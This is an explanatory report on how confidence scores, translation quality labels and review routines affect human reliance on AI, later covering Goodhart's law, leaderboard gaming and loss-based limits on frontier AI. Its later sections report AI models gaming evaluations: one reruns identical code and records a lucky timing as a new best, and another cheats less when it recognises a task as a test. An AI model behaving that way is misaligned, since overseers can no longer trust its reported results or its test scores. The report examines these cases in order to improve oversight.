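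The script almost guarantees a gap like this if people follow the labels. Suppose participants get a quarter of the puzzles right alone, close to the 26% in a pilot study, and always accept confident answers and ignore hesitant ones. If four of the eight calibrated answers are right, they will finish with five correct instead of two, a gain of 38 points. If four of the seven miscalibrated answers are wrong, they will accept four confident errors, ignore three correct answers, and lose 14 points. The 20-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much a realistic confidence score would help. The interesting finding is that people followed the labels, though not completely. Some may have recognised a right answer once they saw it, whatever the label.

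When a participant had a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, the participant usually kept the wrong answer (odds ratio 6.29, where 1 would mean that keeping and switching were equally common). When the AI offered the right answer with high confidence, participants usually switched (odds ratio 0.54). High confidence also made them more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

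Only 8 of the 15 high and low labels pointed the right way, so overall the labels were hardly more useful than a coin toss. Participants seem to have noticed little of this. On a four-point scale, they rated the AI's help only slightly higher on calibrated puzzles (2.21) than on miscalibrated ones (2.09), but clearly higher when the AI was confident (2.48) than when it wasn't (1.87). Everyone got the same puzzles with the same labels, so part of the 18-point gap between conditions could come from differences in puzzle difficulty.

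This experiment is as much about discrimination as calibration. The "calibrated" labels perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and the "miscalibrated" labels are exactly reversed. Real scores usually fall between these extremes.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the general level of the scores instead, which is closer to what calibration normally means. Their 126 participants had to say which of three cities a photo came from. They answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage for its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups:

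| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in people's accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who noticed that the confidence was off | 12 of 42 | | 11 of 42 |

People lost about 40% of the benefit when the AI's stated confidence was shifted ten points in either direction. They rejected more good advice when the AI understated its confidence and accepted more bad advice when it overstated it. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

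In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on practice photos. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Overall, they did no better than people who were not warned.

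The design of Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment may explain why its results seem to contradict this. Higher confidence scores raised people's estimates of the chance that a prediction was right by about 7 percentage points, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Each person saw either only high scores (0.8 to 1) or only low ones (0.5 to 0.8), so the scores were less useful for telling predictions apart. Participants also knew the model's stated accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues' first participants had only confidence scores to go on. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated the accuracy as a fact and the confidence as an estimate.

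Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. This fits the experiments with reviews and faces, where people followed a good AI too little and anything that made them follow it more helped. But exaggeration is risky because it does harm when people already follow the AI enough, and Li and colleagues' participants lost accuracy when the AI overstated its confidence by only ten points.

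### Scores for explanations that people cannot check

A plausible explanation can make an AI system's wrong answer very convincing. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scoring the explanations would help. Participants judged an AI's answers to questions about pictures without seeing the pictures, as a blind user might have to. In one example, the AI says that a photo shows noon because the shadows suggest a high sun and there is a clock on the building. The right answer is afternoon, and the explanation doesn't include the time on the clock.

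He and colleagues compute two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of details in the explanation that a second AI model confirms from the picture. *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The noon explanation gets 0.50 for fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness, and their product is about 0.29.

Some participants saw one of these scores, both, or their product. A control group saw the explanation with no score, and another group saw a random number. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements for each of two sets of questions. On one set, A-OKVQA, people who saw the product of the scores were right 11.1 percentage points more often than the control group. They were 15.4 points less likely to believe a wrong answer and 5.3 points less likely to reject a right one.

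False belief and wrongful rejection both fell, which is better evidence than a rise in accuracy alone, because a score that simply made people more suspicious would have reduced false belief but increased wrongful rejection. The real scores also helped more than the random number did, so the benefit didn't come from just having a figure on the screen. However, participants could answer "unsure", and the accuracy figures leave those answers out. If the scores led people to say "unsure" about the harder questions, accuracy would have gone up without anyone judging better.

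In a study by He and colleagues, people did about equally well whether the same numbers were labelled visual fidelity, contrastiveness or a general "AI confidence". They apparently used the number without thinking much about what it measured. A supplier could therefore call a weak score "confidence", and users might treat it like any other score.

Replacing numbers with descriptions had mixed results. For fidelity, participants saw which details the second model had and hadn't confirmed, and they became more accurate and less likely to believe wrong answers. For contrastiveness, they saw which other answers the explanation would also support, and their accuracy fell. Perhaps a list of plausible alternatives gives people more to think about without helping them choose.

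He et al. also conclude that calibration matters for how useful a score is. They showed people four kinds of score under the same label and found that expected calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. But with only four kinds of score to compare, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong more than 20% of the time.

The results for the full set of A-OKVQA questions, averaged over three AI models, suggest another explanation:

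| Score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Average score of right answers minus average score of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| Average of the two | 0.084 | 0.187 |
| Product of the two | 0.184 | 0.301 |

The product helped people most in the main comparison. It has the worst calibration of the four but is the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, so this ability, called discrimination, could explain the benefit at least as well as calibration does.

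He and colleagues based their claim on calibration measured on the 100 questions that participants saw, but calibration can differ a lot between sets of questions. On MMMU-Pro, a more complex set, multiplying the two scores gives a lower calibration error (0.18) than averaging them (0.34). The product of two scores between 0 and 1 is never higher than their average, so it suits questions that the AI often gets wrong. A supplier's calibration figure also depends on the cases used to measure it, so it may not hold if the AI is right more or less often on the buyer's cases.

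### Translations that the user cannot read

A doctor who doesn't read Chinese can't check instructions machine-translated into Chinese before sending a patient home with them. Without a score, people in this position often rely on the output because they have no alternative. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 museum visitors to find a lost item by following messages translated from Spanish, some with errors. Visitors who weren't bilingual often relied on bad translations, in many cases because they had no way to assess them rather than because they thought the translations were right. Those who knew no Spanish didn't notice awkward English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one.

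Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of help. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish, who had to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Ten of the 20 translations were safe. Participants decided once without help and once with one of these:

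| Help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |
| A short assessment written by an AI model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| A table of questions, with answers from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |

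All of these except the highlights led to significantly better decisions than no help. The written assessment, a direct judgment of the translation's quality, led more people to abandon a right decision than any other kind of help did. People still rated it as helpful as the question table, with both at 4.39 out of 5. A hospital that asked its staff which tool they liked would have missed this difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about 18 people and the researchers had planted most of the errors.

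Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues gave doctors a similar choice in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023). They showed 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations. About three in ten already used Google Translate for such instructions at least once a month. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient and said how confident they were. After a first round without help, 30 of them saw a quality label and 35 saw a back-translation.

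The physicians with labels made better decisions overall, on a measure that gives more credit for confident, correct decisions, but those with back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors.

The labels came from a program that scores translations from −1 to 1, and they were often wrong about danger. Three bilingual physicians had agreed on how much harm each translation could do:

| Label | No or mild risk | Moderate risk | High or life-threatening risk |
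|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the original | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Most of the meaning kept | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Only some of the meaning kept | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine harmful translations had one of the two better labels. Translations scoring above 0.101 got the best label and those scoring below 0.072 got the worst, so a change of 0.03 on a scale two points long could move a translation from the worst label to the best.

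Choosing between the label and the back-translation is much like choosing between the hospital's systems A and B, because the label gives better results overall but the back-translation does better on the errors that can kill someone. Back-translation can hide an error or add one, and in a study by Zouhar and colleagues that both translation papers cite, it made people more confident about their translations without improving the result. But it gives the doctor something to compare with the original. A doctor who sees the wrong drug in the back-translation knows what to worry about, whereas the label "most of the meaning kept" could refer to a clumsy phrase or a missing dose.

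### What carries over to professionals

These experiments differ in what they measured and in how much the participants had to lose:

| Experiment | Participants | Main outcome | What a wrong decision cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 1,994 online workers | How often they followed the model | At most a 10-cent bonus |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | 1,224 online workers | Following, belief and trust | A chance of a $1 bonus |
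| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 adults | Accuracy before and after advice | A puzzle answer |
| Li and colleagues | 126 in each experiment | Following, trust and gain in accuracy | A photo quiz answer |
| He and colleagues | 30 per condition and question set | Accuracy, false belief, wrongful rejection | A small bonus |
| Ki and colleagues | 73 English speakers | Accuracy and changed decisions | A possible $2 bonus |
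| Mehandru and colleagues | 65 physicians | Accuracy weighted by confidence | Nothing, since the patients were imaginary |

Results on attitudes are the least useful for predicting what professionals will do. In the speed-dating experiment, confidence scores changed what people believed about a prediction but hardly changed whether they followed it. In the museum study, people followed translations that they didn't particularly believe in. Results on agreement are more useful, and results on accuracy are the most useful when they count believing wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones separately.

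Professionals probably also tend to follow an AI more when it comes with a higher score. The Greek teachers who marked student work deferred to an algorithm despite their low opinion of AI grading, so experience doesn't always prevent this. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, partly because most participants were bad at their task and professionals usually aren't. Suppose a layperson is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right 73% of the time, so a score that makes the layperson defer more often will help. If a specialist is right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, the specialist is right in 68% of their disagreements, so a score that makes the specialist defer more often will lead to more mistakes.

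But specialists have this advantage only on questions within their specialty. The physicians in the translation experiment were experts in medicine but beginners in Chinese, and a quality label misled them about the thing they most needed to know. Whether someone could check the answer without the score is probably a better predictor of how they will use the score than whether they are a professional.

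Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they usually are at work. Nine of the physicians' 28 sentences were harmful, because the researchers chose error-prone ones. An earlier study of Google Translate, which Mehandru and colleagues cite, found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones. People who see one bad translation in every 50 sentences may well stop looking for errors, and an experiment in which about a third of the sentences are bad can't measure that.

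It is also unclear how much people's reliance would change if the stakes were higher. Bonuses had no detectable effect on reliance in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and hardly any in Beck and colleagues' work on company reports, but these were only a few cents or dollars. Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

Professionals may also get less feedback than the online workers did. After making predictions about 20 speed dates, the workers saw how often the model had been right, and that count soon mattered more to them than the advertised accuracy. A doctor who gives a patient dosing instructions mistranslated into Chinese may never learn of the error. The patient might take the wrong amount or go to a different hospital, leaving the doctor with only the original score to go by.

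## Presenting scores so that people keep checking

A doctor who has only a score to go by will tend to follow it, so the hospital has to decide what to show beside each answer and what to ask the doctor to do with it. A good design helps people catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, but many of the designs researchers have tested only make people accept more or fewer outputs overall, whether right or wrong.

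### One number or several

*Combining Quality Measures Into Composites*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes three ways to show a composite score in a public report: alone, with a list of the measures in it, or with a score for each measure. The agency gives no firm rule for choosing among them, but it recommends showing the composite first and letting readers open the details.

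A report can also show the components alone. *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star Rankings of Nursing Homes* explains that this often confuses people because a nursing home may do well on one indicator and badly on another, which leaves the reader without a clear message. In 2008 the US government added a composite rating of one to five stars to its nursing-home website. An evaluation found that the rating was associated with lower demand for the worst-rated homes and higher demand for the best-rated ones. For hospitals, the evidence is mixed on whether report cards affect patients' choices, according to *The elicitation of patient and physician preferences for calculating consumer-based composite measures*.

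The nursing-home result suggests that people act on a composite, but it isn't evidence that they look beyond it. If the hospital's board saw system A's mean of 0.87 first, it might never open the page showing that 30 in every 100 documents contain a dangerous error. Any metric with a minimum requirement therefore belongs on the first screen, next to the composite. The other components can go on a later page.

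### Ranges in place of single figures

A range shows that a figure is uncertain, which might make people more careful. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 51 US gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries for companies such as Uber. A tool recommended working hours and estimated each driver's earnings. One group saw the weekly average, a second saw an average for each day, a third saw the weekly average with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, and a fourth saw the same range with more cautious wording.

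Chen and colleagues expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. But before the drivers had tried the tool, their trust averaged 4.18 out of 5 with a range, 3.37 with the cautious wording, and 3.34 with a single weekly figure. After seven days of use, the groups did not differ significantly. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they had focused on the optimistic figure to some extent.

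The groups were small, and only 33 drivers finished the study. The study also measured trust and continued use, not whether drivers checked the estimates. A hospital should still report a range, because a single figure overstates what its test showed, but it shouldn't expect the range to make staff careful. Describing the range in terms of errors might help. "Between 9 and 19 of every 100 documents may contain a dangerous error" gives the same interval for system B as "81% to 91% accurate", but it also names the problem staff need to look for.

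### Why more information can fail

Extra information takes time to read, and people may treat it as a reason not to check the output. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, and the third saw an explanation from a second AI, which the instructions said would "check the answer".

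| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Second AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the paper's figures for acceptance and overall accuracy. People with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Their overall accuracy was 81%, compared with 86% for people with the article, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy and speed might well choose the explanation. For a reviewer with 200 answers a day, the explanation would cut the work from about two and a half hours to under an hour and a half.

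The second AI hardly checked the answers. The researchers had instructed it to justify each one, although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. People trusted the explanation no more than others trusted the article, but they placed more trust in the AI whose answers they were checking (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1). They may have taken the check as evidence that the answers were sound. A score could have the same effect, since it also suggests that something has already examined the answer, but the experiment didn't test scores.

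The three paragraphs gave people something to compare with the answer, much as a back-translation does for a doctor who can't read Chinese. But they also led people to reject more right answers, perhaps when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them.

### Warnings and practice

The easiest design to implement is a warning before use. Peters and Scharlau (2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*) had 131 people sort images, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to about 45%, and then recovered. Half of the participants read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read that the AI was generally good but could make some errors, and that they should use it.

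The advice helped the warned group slightly less. On a measure of how well people told the two kinds of image apart, warned participants improved by 0.85 and the others by 0.89, with overlapping 95% intervals. Warned participants gained less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups accepted about 77% of the advice. This is weak evidence that warnings do harm, but it gives no reason to rely on general warnings, which don't tell people which answers are wrong.

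Practice at finding a system's errors might teach people to keep checking it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised on eight other reviews. They judged whether the AI was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and saw how well they had done.

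After the practice, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. They also became slightly worse at keeping their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, so they hadn't learned to recognise its errors.

One likely reason is that the AI was wrong in half of the practice cases but only a fifth of the real ones. The researchers chose the higher error rate for practice to encourage a critical attitude, but it also made the AI look worse than it was. The drop in switching was largest in the group that saw the AI's errors first. A hospital that trains staff on bad translations should therefore also tell them how often such errors occur, and include good translations early in the session.

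### Making people think before they accept

Some designs force people to form their own view before they accept an answer. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested three with 34 employees of a large company. Each employee answered eight questions about matters such as parental leave and travel. An AI had drafted an answer to each question, but half of the drafts had no basis in the company's documents. Depending on their group, participants had to write their own answer first, had to read the document first, or saw highlights on the passages most similar to the draft. Each participant used their group's design for half of the questions.

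The designs did not significantly improve the answers (p = 0.079), and they did not reduce the harm from made-up drafts. With 34 people, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. There was also little over-reliance to prevent, because participants used only 13% of the made-up drafts, compared with 92% of the sound ones. Some participants added the AI's wrong statement to a correct answer. One final answer said that employees could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay, and then that they should use their own card.

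Ashktorab and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants in that study chose between options instead of writing text, so they couldn't combine their answer with the AI's. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that staff would try to get around them.

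Answering first doesn't guarantee that people will resist bad advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients before seeing a simulated AI's advice. They then saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

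Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed what people saw according to their latest rating:

| Trust | What the system did | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Gave reasons for its answer | Inappropriate reliance fell by 9% to 38%, and final accuracy rose by 10% to 19% |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Inappropriate reliance fell by 19% to 36%, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20% |
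| Above 8 | Made people wait ten seconds before deciding | Over-reliance fell |
| Below 5 | Displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds | No clear benefit |

Inappropriate reliance here is the rate of over-reliance plus the rate of under-reliance. The 38% figure is the best result from several comparisons, and it covers only moments when trust was low and the person had first disagreed with the AI. Each condition had 20 or 30 people. The supporting reasons came with a 15-second wait, so the delay may explain part of their effect.

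Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. With an overconfident AI, constant counter-arguments left highly trusting people worse off than no explanation. People may stop reading text that appears beside every answer.

A clinic would struggle to copy the adaptive design, because doctors won't rate their trust after every case and rarely learn the right answer immediately. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but the estimates were not accurate enough. The ten-second pause is easier to adopt. A clinic couldn't trigger it based on a doctor's trust, but could reserve it for outputs where an error would be most serious, such as those containing a dose.

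### A routine for daily use

None of these designs is reliable enough to replace measurement. A hospital that uses scores to decide which outputs a person checks can follow this routine:

1. Test the scores on local cases, including separately for each important group.
2. Set the score below which a person must review the output.
3. Audit a random share of the outputs above that score.
4. Record what reviewers decide, including every override.

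The first step is needed because a score can be calibrated on average but wrong for every group. Suppose translations with a score of 0.9 are right 97% of the time in Spanish and 83% of the time in Chinese. If the hospital sends equal numbers in each language, 90% are right overall and the score looks calibrated. Testing 100 documents per language with that score would measure each rate to within about 4 to 7 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the gap. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the system.

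For the second step, the hospital can reuse the rule for deciding when a human check is worth its cost. With the costs from that example, a check is worthwhile when an output's chance of being right is below 0.895. The hospital should estimate that chance from the share of outputs that were right in its own test, not from the printed score. In the clerk's three-bin example, answers in the high bin had an average score of 0.90, just above the threshold for skipping review, but all of them need review because only 70% were right.

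The software can use a score to choose outputs for review without showing the score to the reviewer, who then can't defer to it. If the randomly audited outputs arrive in the same queue, the reviewer also can't assume that everything in it scored badly. None of these trials tested this arrangement.

### Why auditing only low scores misses confident errors

Ashktorab and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. This saves effort, but if a hospital checks outputs only in those cases, it will never learn how often confident outputs are wrong.

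Suppose the hospital sends out 1,000 translated documents a month. Its software gives 800 of them a score of at least 0.9, and the supplier says that 98% of such documents are free of dangerous errors. A translator checks the other 200:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 800 | 200 |
| Documents with a dangerous error | 80 | 60 |
| Documents checked | 0 | 200 |
| Errors found | 0 | 60 |

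The supplier's figure implies 16 bad documents in the high-scoring group, but there are 80. The translator would find 60 errors a month whether that group contained 16 bad documents, 80 or 400. After a year, the translator has read 2,400 documents, but the hospital has learned nothing about the high-scoring ones.

The records can even look better while the service gets worse. Suppose an update raises the software's confidence scores and moves 100 documents from the low group to the high one, 40 of them with dangerous errors. The translator now finds 20 errors a month instead of 60, but the number of bad documents that reach patients unchecked has risen from 80 to 120.

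Before the update, a random audit of 5% of the high-scoring documents would have exposed the problem. The translator would have checked 40 more documents a month, for $1,200 ($30 each), and found about four with dangerous errors. If the supplier's 98% figure were correct, the chance of finding four or more would be less than 1%. The audit would have had only about a 1.5% chance of missing the problem by finding no such documents.

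Four errors in 40 documents gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%. Three months of audits with the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 6% to 17%. To support the supplier's claim, the hospital would need 149 audited documents in a row without a dangerous error, which would take nearly four months. It should choose the documents at random, because staff who pick them will tend to choose ones that look suspicious. It may also want to audit a larger share in languages with few patients, where 5% could be only one document a month.

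The fourth step, recording decisions, lets the hospital check the reviewers' judgment. For each reviewed output, the hospital should keep the score, the reviewer's decision, the reason for any override and, where possible, what turned out to be correct. A second translator can then check a sample of both overrides and acceptances, since the override rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer was right.

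Recording a decision should take the same effort whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the score. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure missed more errors. If a hospital requires a written reason for overrides but lets reviewers accept with one click, its reviewers may also miss more errors. The hospital could ask for a few words in both cases.

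### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act includes duties on accuracy and over-reliance for systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary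 competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the latest amendments postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the amendments mainly bought time.

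The duty on automation bias requires awareness, but the experiment with warnings gives little reason to think that awareness is enough. A provider might try to meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, which probably wouldn't change how staff work. The declared accuracy will usually come from the provider's own tests, which don't have to match the buyer's cases. A hospital that signs a contract now can ask for more than the Act requires, including results by patient group, notice of every update, and access to the scores and outputs it needs for its audits.

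## When a score becomes a release condition or a limit

Suppose the hospital pays its translation supplier in full only if at least 90% of the documents in a 200-document test are free of dangerous errors. The supplier has ten versions of its system, and each has a true error-free rate of 86%. Any one version has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier tests all ten on separate sets of documents and reports the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 46%, even though the translations are no better.

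The supplier could also tune the system to the kind of document in the test, or neglect qualities that the test leaves out, such as fluency. Developers of frontier models could do the same when permission to release a model or train a stronger one depends on a score.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

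El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. For example, a supplier that left difficult sentences out of its translations would have fewer errors to report, but patients would be worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such differences are common enough, the highest scores are mostly due to them.

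*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified. Two of them matter most here. One is selection: a measure is never perfect, so whatever scores best is usually lucky as well as good. The other is deliberate gaming. (The remaining two are that the link between measure and goal can break at extreme values, and that raising the measure may not affect the goal at all, as when someone adds neat formatting to a bad translation.)

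A retest on new documents will show whether luck raised the score, because the supplier's chosen version will then score 86% on average. The retest may not reveal gaming, since a system tuned to please the graders will probably please them on new documents too. The hospital should therefore test only the version it will install, on documents the supplier has never seen, and have its own clinicians check some of the grades.

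AI agents can also repeat a measurement until they get a good result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. At the end, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. Its notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement".

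### The best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of the user votes behind Chatbot Arena's ranking, covering 243 models. It found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest-rated one may also get a model that users really prefer, but its published rating will still tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can buy.

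Companies whose models appear more often in the Arena also collect more of its users' questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies can do this honestly, since training on what users ask is a reasonable way to serve them. But a hospital whose questions are nothing like the Arena's can't assume the model would be any better at answering them.

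Cohere employees helped write the paper, and Cohere had submitted models to the Arena and believed that users saw them too rarely. The proposed rules, which would also apply to Cohere, would require the Arena to publish every result permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A buyer can likewise ask a supplier how many versions it tested and request all the scores.

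### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better in a test than in real work even if its developer never intended this. In peralice's experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of being tested as they improve, and today's main auditing methods to work less well.

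Suppose a company will release a model only if it cheats in at most 5% of test runs. The model cheats in 10% of real jobs but in only 2% of the runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, its measured rate is 3.6% and it passes:

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%$$

More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model cheats on tests, when the company needs to know how often it cheats in real work. Retraining the model until it passes could make things worse, because it could pass by learning to spot tests instead of learning not to cheat. The company would do better to audit a random sample of real work after a limited release and compare the cheating rate in that sample with the rate on the test.

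### OpenAI's case for a limit on loss

In late 2026, the leading developers began to discuss "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of more capable models until people can control them reliably. They need a measure for deciding when to slow down, and Pachocki proposes one based on pretraining loss.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts new text after the first stage:

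$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, its loss over the two would be 0.92. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, which is 2.5 in this example, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

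Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be. A benchmark can reveal only the abilities its designers chose to test. Measuring loss also doesn't require the model to perform a task, so a model recognizing that it is being tested is probably less of a problem.

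Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit. To start the process, OpenAI published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

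OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching change. Someone who followed only a capability index would have missed this acceleration, which may be a warning sign.

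### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the capability index:

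| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

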